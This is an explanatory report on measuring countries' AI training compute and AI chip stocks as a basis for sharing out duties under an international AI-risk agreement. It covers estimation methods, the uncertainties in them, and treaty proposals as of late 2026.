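# National training compute and AI chip stocks as measures of a country's contribution to AI risk

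## Why count compute when sharing out duties for AI risk

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence, or the hardware that can supply it. National compute measures estimate how much of it each country accounts for. Governments want these estimates for industrial policy and export control. They could also use them in an international agreement on AI risk. AI risk here means the danger that advanced systems cause severe harm across borders, for instance through cyberattacks, help with designing a pathogen, or a loss of human control.

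The parties to an agreement on AI risk would have to decide who pays for inspections, who admits inspectors and who slows down the training of new systems. Identical duties for the United States and Uruguay would make little sense. If the duties differ, the parties need a rule for setting them. Negotiators in other fields have often used numerical rules. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Members of the United Nations pay into its regular budget on a scale that starts from national income.

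AI has no agreed measure equivalent to tonnage or income. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based international organisation, recommends that obligations vary with a country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation". It draws on the climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and the special treatment that developing countries receive in world trade law. The report gives no formula, so two governments could accept its recommendation and still disagree about what either must do.

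Ideally, the formula would use each state's risk contribution, the part of global AI risk that traces back to that state. Nobody can observe this directly, because the worst outcomes have not happened and so there is no record of past losses. Experts also disagree widely about how likely those outcomes are. Compute is the leading candidate to stand in for risk contribution.

### Training, inference and the units of compute

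Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well on a very large body of data. Running the finished model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. Both training and inference consist mostly of simple arithmetic on decimal numbers, and one such operation is called a FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Researchers write these very large totals as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

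AI chips are processors that perform a great many of these operations at once. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts convert mixed chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same combined peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, some 65% more than in the quarter before, but the combined computing power of its shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is still an imperfect unit, because memory and the links between chips also limit useful work. By Epoch AI's figures,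 the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The word "compute" covers both hardware and operations, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it in both senses. The difference matters for a treaty. Installed chips are a stock: they exist on a given date, and their capacity is a speed, in FLOP per second. A training run is a flow: it delivers a total, in FLOP, over weeks or months. A power station's capacity and the electricity it generates in a winter stand in the same relation. The conversion is

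training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time in seconds.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. A developer that ran 10,000 of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of peak speed would use about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Extending the run to 200 days would double the training compute without changing the stock of chips.

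*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from faster chips and 33% from longer training. Even an accurate count of chips would have missed the third that came from longer training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes FLOP caps from hardware caps. A FLOP cap limits the operations a developer can use in each period, whereas a hardware cap limits the capacity of its machines, so the developer can respond by running them for longer.

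A cluster's specifications show whether it could complete a training run of a given size in a reasonable time, so a country's chip stock limits how much training compute it can use in a given period. But the size of the stock doesn't show how the chips are used. Developers use their chips for research, training and inference, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains, and the mix varies between companies.

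### The argument for compute as a stand-in for risk

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the classic case for governments to pay attention to AI hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that governments could use compute to see what developers were doing, steer resources and enforce rules. They were not writing about how to share out duties among states, but the argument for measuring countries' contributions to AI risk by their compute borrows their premises: advanced AI needs a great deal of compute, and compute is physical, countable and made by few suppliers, so it can stand in for a risk that nobody can measure directly.

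The evidence for the need is good. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months for 13 years, growing by a factor of 350 million. The amount of computation that a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more on ever larger clusters. They spent because of scaling laws, regularities that researchers had found by training many models of different sizes. In the simplest version a model's prediction error L falls with compute C as

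L = a × C^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the results. Every tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error by the same percentage. The law says less about particular abilities, which may appear suddenly as models grow, so a number of FLOP does not translate into a list of things a model can do. The appetite for hardware has lasted, at any rate. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that chips and computing time took 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown.

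The premise that compute can be counted rests on a comparison with the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues graded each ingredient, and the finished model, on four properties: detectability (how easily outsiders notice large-scale use), excludability (how easily an owner can keep others from using it), quantifiability, and concentration of supply.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
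|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These grades are the authors' judgements, made for the following reasons. A large cluster contains thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and sits in a building that needs permits and cooling. Two users cannot occupy the same chip at once, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Skilled people are hard to compare, since measures such as citation counts favour some fields and older researchers.

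Excludability, the ability to deny others chips, matters to a government that wants to withhold them but hardly at all to one that only wants to count them. Concentrated supply does help with counting, because customs entries and the records of a few sellers can cover most of the market. Supply is still concentrated, though less so than in 2024. Nearly all leading chips come from factories of the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, and on memory mostly from three manufacturers. But Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, now has its Ascend chips made through a separate supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. A rival of China would find these chips the hardest to count.

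The step from counting compute to estimating risk is the weakest. It assumes that more compute makes a model more capable, that a more capable model can have larger effects, and that some of those effects are harmful. Sastry and colleagues call compute one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, all else being equal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* more cautiously treats large training runs as a rough proxy for danger, chosen partly because they are easier to discuss than the danger itself. For military systems, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) hypothesizes a close link between compute and particular risks, and argues for compute limits only if research confirms that link.

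*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that officials adopted compute as a proxy for risk because they could measure it. US rules, it says, came to define dangerous models by their size and training compute, when assessing what the models could be used for would have been more relevant. The objection has force, because a quantity can be easy to measure without tracking risk, and whether compute does so needs separate evidence.

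Using compute to compare states requires a step from capabilities to risk that the case for controlling compute did not need. Sastry and colleagues suggest that information about data centres can help estimate a state's AI capabilities, but equally capable states can contribute different amounts of risk if one takes more care. Suppose two countries each hold a million H100-equivalents, but only one requires safety testing and strong protection against theft of model weights. A compute figure would give them equal shares. Negotiators might accept that to keep the rule simple, or might correct for it with a second measure, but they could not learn about the difference in care from the chips alone.

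### Three tests for a compute figure

A compute figure is a suitable basis for sharing out duties only if it tracks risk, analysts can estimate it with tolerable error, and a rival state can check it. A figure can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

A measure tracks risk if states with higher figures generally contribute more to the danger. Training compute can fail to do this, because a developer might train a specialised model for designing pathogens with a tiny fraction of the compute used for a general chatbot. That model would add almost nothing to the national total, though it could be among the most dangerous systems in the country. Inference compute has a related weakness, since a few uses of a model may carry far more risk than millions of ordinary ones.

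Chip smuggling makes a country's compute hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all China's compute. An error that large would not change the broad ranking, in which the United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%. But it would matter a great deal if a treaty made China's duties proportional to its share.

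Checking another country's compute requires stronger evidence than estimating it, because the state doing the checking has reason to distrust the figures it receives. In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters to the US government. These reports could have given Washington a good national figure, but Beijing could not have confirmed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Beijing could have spotted large data centres by satellite, but satellites cannot show which chips are inside, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines and no AI supercomputer. Satellites also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or serving an old one.

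### The position in December 2026

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how governments came to apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, through laws such as the EU AI Act. These rules bind developers regardless of their country's share of the world's compute.

The policy that came closest to attaching consequences to national compute figures was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a US export rule issued in January 2025. It gave trusted allies easy access to advanced chips, barred sales to countries of concern and set compute quotas for the rest. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. Under the rule, the US decided as a supplier how much compute other countries could buy, but it did not assign them duties in proportion to the compute they had.

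Draft treaties mostly rely on limits that apply to an activity wherever it takes place, so nobody has to work out a country's share. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four specify compute limits, and the level at which they would prohibit a training run varies from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the limits open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a complete draft text, describes many of its numbers as guesses that need further study. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international schemes also depend on technology that is not yet ready, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did.

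One of the newest proposals counts compute by company. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI developers log all their computing work and disclose what share of it goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when a company agrees to slow down. They argue that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. The scheme needs access to internal records, which states have so far not offered one another.

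As of early December 2026, no agreement assigns duties by share of compute, and the proposals described here do not include one. The United States and China, the two countries with the most compute, have at least begun talks. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of results from that week's summit in Washington published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, but nothing on compute. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear even which kinds of incident would justify using the channel.

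Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

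In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. This matters for any measure based on compute, because the controls give Beijing a reason to hide how many chips China has obtained, and a treaty that tied duties to that total would give it another. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

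## How the training compute of a country's models is estimated

Analysts estimate a country's training compute by adding up the compute used to train each of its developers' models. Leading developers seldom publish these figures, so analysts estimate them from either the size of the model and its training data or the hardware and the training time. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the guide to its database of AI models, describes both methods. Epoch AI prefers to work from the model and its data when enough details are public, because calculating from hardware usually requires guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

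### Counting operations and counting hardware

A language model reads text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. It processes each token with its weights, which are also called parameters. Each parameter costs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. During training the program then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

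training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the formula counts every pass. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active parameters.

The hardware method multiplies the chips' combined running time by their peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that speed the run achieves.

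DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because the company published the inputs for both methods. It is a historical example, since the largest known run has used about 150 times as much compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

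6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

An analyst who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get a figure 18 times too high.

DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. That peak is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so at full speed the chips would have performed

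(2.788 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

At a utilisation of one third, this also comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A utilisation of one third is close to the 38.9% that DeepSeek's engineers measured on the company's cluster of 2,048 H800s (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). At 38.9%, the hardware method gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the 2.664 million GPU-hours of the main training stage. This is 12% more than the simple formula gives, mostly because the formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. Under a different convention for counting attention, the same run had a utilisation of 43.7%.

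The two methods are not fully independent, because engineers calculate utilisation from an operation count. Their agreement mainly confirms that the published token count and chip-hours are consistent with each other. Zhao and colleagues measured a speed of 273 billion tokens a day. At that speed, the cluster would have taken 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, to process the training data, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported.

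Outsiders rarely have a measured utilisation figure for a training run. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs, which would put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 3 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Some recent runs fall below that range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the main training stage on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Assuming the typical range would have overstated that run's compute by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4.

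The number format is another source of error, because chips run faster when they store numbers with fewer digits. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the H800's peak speed about 50% higher in the compact FP8 format than in the standard one. DeepSeek did much of its training in FP8, but its engineers measured utilisation against the standard peak. Combining the FP8 peak with a utilisation of one third would give 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^24.

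### Epoch AI's database

Most international comparisons of training compute draw on Epoch AI's database, which covers more than 3,700 models from 1950 to the present. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the database only includes models that are reliably documented, learn from data and have actually been trained. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, was highly cited, had over a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars to train or had similar historical importance.

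The database has a training compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%, according to Epoch AI. It records the number of chips for 860 models and the utilisation for only 63. Most of the figures therefore involve some guesswork, and Epoch AI grades them by how far off they could be. It expects, with 90% probability, that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" figure, 10 of a "likely" one and about 31 of a "speculative" one. For a speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP, the true value could thus be anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

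When a developer discloses nothing useful for estimating a model's training compute, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from the model's performance. Its analysts collect benchmark scores (results on standard tests) for models whose compute they know, and fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. They then use each curve to convert the model's score into a compute estimate, and take the median of these estimates. Because developers get better performance from the same compute over time, the analysts fit the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

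Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute was known, with the true figures hidden. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The method overestimated all three Chinese models in the test, putting DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its true compute, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at nearly twice and Qwen-2 slightly too high. The errors for the Llama 3 models went in both directions. Three models are too few to establish a national bias, but such a bias is plausible because the method will overestimate the compute used by any country whose developers are unusually efficient.

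Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering, so the curves from earlier models do not fit them. The fallback is therefore unavailable for many of the strongest models released since late 2024.

### Thin data since early 2025

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released that model in July 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs had kept growing at that rate, they would now use roughly ten times as much compute as Grok 4 did.

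The largest training runs may have stopped growing so fast, or developers may have stopped revealing their size. There is some evidence for both. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the big companies put their effort into more efficient training, and reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. On disclosure, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. The best available figure for Mythos was around 10^27 FLOP, a speculation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt based on Anthropic's total supply of compute.

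On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and remarked that AI companies rarely share such data. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. The release also states that most of the Claude models of 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later training stages, and that many used considerably less, as backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Mythos to have used more.

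Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, was 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above even the loose ceiling that Anthropic now gives for most of its newer models. Either Anthropic's later training runs were smaller or Epoch AI's estimate was too high.

Estimates of a country's total training compute leave out unannounced models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the largest models of any period would generally become public. A developer that kept its strongest model for internal use would break that assumption, and its country's total would omit what may be the developer's largest training run.

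### From models to countries

To turn estimates for models into national figures, an analyst has to assign each model to a country. Epoch AI records the country or countries of the organisation that developed the model. None of the common rules depends on where the chips were, so a training run by an American company in a Norwegian data centre counts as American.

Models from multinational developers are harder to assign to one country. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Flash under both the United Kingdom and the United States, because its developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. An analyst could assign such a model's compute to the parent company's country, divide it among the countries, or put it in a separate multinational category. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides the compute equally among the listed countries, so that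 every operation counts once. This method is simple, but it doesn't reflect how much of the work, money or hardware each country supplied.

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* counts every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, instead of adding up the models' training compute. It assigns each model to a country by the location of its authors' institutions. A model with authors in two countries counts once for each, so the national counts can add up to more than the worldwide total.

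A table that Epoch AI published in mid-2025 can be used to work out how much the rule matters. It lists 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and estimates the training compute of 25 of them. These estimates total 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP. The shares under different rules are as follows.

| Rule | United States | China | Others |
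|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP by developer's home country, with Google as American | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| The same, with Google's models split between the US and UK | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| FLOP by home country, without Grok-3 | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| FLOP by home country, with Grok 4 added | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Number of models, including those without an estimate | 79% | 12% | 9% |

How Google is treated changes the American share by only three percentage points, though it determines whether Britain appears at all. Single training runs matter more. Grok-3, xAI's model of February 2025, accounts for 37% of the total. Removing it raises China's share from 7% to 11%, while keeping it and adding its successor, Grok 4, lowers China's share to 5%. The compute used by China's developers is the same in all three cases. If a treaty set China's duties in proportion to its share, one American company's decision to start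 a very large run could cut those duties by almost a third.

These percentages describe mid-2025, and more recent data are less precise. Poleg adds up the compute of Epoch AI's notable models by year of publication and finds, using data up to August 2026, that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The American lead in training compute also appears wider than the 72% to 10% lead in hardware. However, the two comparisons cover different periods and different kinds of compute, which may explain part of the difference.

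Missing estimates distort every share measured in FLOP. All eight models without a figure in Epoch AI's table came from OpenAI or Google, so the American share was probably higher than 90%. Poleg also has to leave out any model that lacks a compute estimate. When such models are left out, a country's measured share falls if its developers stop publishing, even if they train as much as before. A treaty that used this measure would reward secrecy unless it filled the gaps with deliberately high estimates.

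### What the final run leaves out

These figures cover only the runs that produced a model. They leave out the compute a developer uses beforehand to test ideas in smaller experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that it never releases. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of training the model at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, and notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments.

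Denain and Wu of Epoch AI estimated the size of the omitted part. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu took the estimated FLOP of each company's released models, converted it into dollars using assumptions about utilisation and rental prices, and divided the result by that spending. They compared the models released in a given period with spending from a period three months earlier, because developers pay for compute well before a release. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

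| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research compute, including final runs | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final training runs made up a minority of spending at every company, though the companies differed in size and country. The exact ratios are less certain. About 40% of MiniMax's total training cost came from one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the final-run share of MiniMax's spending drops to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. The ratios also measure spending rather than computing operations. Chips are idle more often during research than during final runs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations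 than of spending.

Leaving out research would not change national shares if the ratio were the same in every country. Denain and Wu suggest that it might differ because a company at the frontier has to find out which ideas work, while a follower can learn from the leader and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. The effect on national shares could be large. Suppose that American developers account for 90% of final-run compute and Chinese developers for 10%, and that OpenAI's ratio holds for all the American developers. China's share of total research compute would then be 4.5% if MiniMax's ratio held for all the Chinese developers, and 8% if Z.ai's did. Data from three companies are not enough to determine which figure is closer.

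Better data on research compute have begun to appear, though mainly for American companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, breaks down how the company allocates its compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from the same month, estimates all the compute that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX) use for research, training and inference. None of the five is Chinese, so the estimates cannot yet be used to compare the United States and China, the two countries with the most compute.

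### Models built on another country's work

Compute is harder to attribute to a country when a developer starts from somebody else's model. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, so anyone can download the model and fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular purpose. Suppose an American company does this with 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI includes the original model's compute in the new model's total, which is sensible for describing what went into the new model. The database would list the new model at about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. An analyst who added up all entries would count DeepSeek's run twice, once for China and once for the United States.

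The usual remedy is to count each base model once. Epoch AI, for example, treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it, as a single model. An analyst could also credit the original run to China and only the additional training to the United States. This is possible for only some models, because the database names a base model for 709 entries but gives the fine-tuning compute for only 260.

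Splitting the compute this way keeps the world total correct but may not reflect each country's contribution to risk. In the example, the American company would be responsible for 3% of the compute behind its model. If its fine-tuning had removed the model's safeguards or taught it to break into computer networks, most of the added danger would come from that 3%. China could fairly object to being assigned the other 97%. The United States could reply that the fine-tuned model would not exist if DeepSeek had kept its weights private. FLOP counts cannot resolve this disagreement, so a treaty would need a separate rule for published weights.

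Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, shows up even less in the figures. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax's training compute would include the operations it used to learn from those exchanges, but not the operations used to generate them or to train Claude. Nobody knows how to decide what fraction of Claude's training compute to credit to China. Distillation can also distort estimates based on benchmark scores, because a model that has learned from a stronger one can score higher than its own compute would predict.

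It is also hard to prove that a model was trained on another model's outputs. Anthropic could examine its records of how customers used Claude, but outsiders usually have only the finished model's behaviour as evidence. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence, since the model could have picked up the habit from AI-generated text on the web.

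## How the AI chips in each country are counted

Counting chips avoids some of the problems of adding up training runs, because each chip is in one place at a time and an analyst can count it without knowing what it computes. Chips are hard to find, however, because most designers don't disclose how many they sell and many data centre owners don't disclose what they have installed. Analysts have tried listing publicly known large clusters, estimating worldwide sales from chip companies' accounts, and tracking shipments through customs records. National figures usually measure hosted compute, which counts chips towards the country where they are located, even when a foreign company rents them.

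### Listing known clusters

A cluster is a group of chips linked so that they can work on one task. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) listed 501 large clusters from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 older ones. They drew mainly on company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and Epoch AI's database of models, and searched the web for details of each cluster's chips, owner, location and opening date. They calculated each cluster's capacity by multiplying the number of chips by their advertised peak speed. The United States had about 75% of the total capacity and China 15%.

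To be listed, a cluster had to be on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading cluster when the new cluster opened. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed about 2,000 similar chips. Leading clusters have grown 2.5-fold a year, so the threshold was about 16 times as high in 2025 as in 2022. The list therefore leaves out small clusters, which lowers the share of a country that spreads its chips over many server rooms.

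Unannounced large clusters are a bigger gap. Pilz and colleagues compared their total with estimates of chip production and concluded that the list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They still consider the national shares broadly representative, but coverage may well differ between countries. Google publishes little about where it deploys its TPUs, which lowers the American total. Information about Chinese clusters is also scarce, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

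Even a modest difference in coverage changes the result. Suppose the list includes 15% of the capacity of every country except China. China's true share is 21% if the list includes 10% of its capacity, and 12% if it includes 20%.

Epoch AI now maintains the list, which includes planned and rumoured clusters as well as working ones, so users have to separate them. For example, it includes a planned campus in Abu Dhabi with about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

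### Working out sales from company accounts

Company accounts can cover the chips that a list of clusters misses, because listed companies report their revenue whether or not their customers announce what they have built. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe how Epoch AI turns revenue into chips. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the calculation for each model is

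chips sold = revenue from AI hardware × share of that revenue from the model ÷ average price.

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter; in the year to January 2025 it came to $102 billion. The split between chip models comes mostly from managers' remarks to investors, and the prices come from analysts and the press. Dividing the revenue from each model by its price gives an estimate of the number of chips sold. Multiplying that number by the model's peak speed relative to an H100 gives a total in H100-equivalents.

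In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's calculation put Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. You et al. think the lower number is more likely, because Huang is unlikely to have rounded 5 million down to 4 million. The count could therefore be off by about a fifth even for the chip with the best price data.

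There is less evidence for other designers. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year. Of this, You et al. attribute roughly $12 billion to Google. They estimate the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its parts and assuming that Broadcom keeps a gross margin of around 60%. This gives about $4,100 for the v6e, a recent model, and $12,000 for its more powerful successor, the v7. Google could buy 2.9 million v6es or 1 million v7s for $12 billion, so the count depends heavily on the assumed mix of models.

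Amazon discloses even less about its Trainium chips, so for Amazon the sales method depends on a census of clusters. The estimate starts from the 1.3 million chips that Epoch AI had measured at two Amazon campuses, partly from satellite images, and assumes that these are about half of the total.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. This implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents, or 19 to 26 million allowing for rounding.

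Total sales exceed installed capacity because buyers need time to put chips into service, and the relative gap is larger when the stock is growing quickly. The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that growth rate, if chips take three months to enter service, only about 74% of the capacity delivered to date is running.

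Such delays distort national shares when they are longer in one country than in another. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing had let some H200s into the mainland but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. A count of sales to Chinese customers might include all of these chips, while a count of chips running in mainland China would include none.

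Cumulative sales also include chips that their owners have since retired. You et al. estimate that chips typically last three to six years, and they count Nvidia's sales only from 2022. At 3.3-fold annual growth, chips more than three years old make up less than 3% of all capacity sold, so retirements hardly affect the total yet. If the total only doubled each year, these older chips would make up 12.5% of it, and retirements would reduce the shares of countries with older chips by more.

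Worldwide sales figures do not show which country received the chips. Nvidia's legal sales to China are easier to isolate than most, because US export controls led it to design models for the Chinese market (the A800, the H800 and later the H20). But revenue from these chips is a poor measure of how much compute China obtained. By Epoch AI's figures, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s.

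Analysts can also sort chips by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure is a minimum for American ownership because it leaves out all other American companies, and it doesn't show how much of the hardware was in the United States.

### Following shipments through customs

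Customs records show where goods went. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, launched on 27 October 2026, combines these records with estimates of domestic production. The 72% American and 10% Chinese shares since 2022 come from this explorer, and the Chinese share includes the chips that China makes itself.

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Packaging is the step that joins processor and memory into a finished chip. Because so much of the world's supply leaves from Taiwan, an analyst can begin with Taiwanese export records.

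The basic calculation for each importing country is

capacity added = imports − re-exports + domestic production that stays in the country.

To count AI chips from customs records, an analyst first has to separate them from other goods, because the product codes for processors and computers also cover ordinary chips and office PCs, as World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* explains. The analyst must then convert the values in the records into numbers of chips. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. If all of that had been spent on racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, it would have bought 2.9 to 3.6 million chips. The real number of AI chips could be higher or lower, because the total includes servers with cheaper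 AI chips and machines with none.

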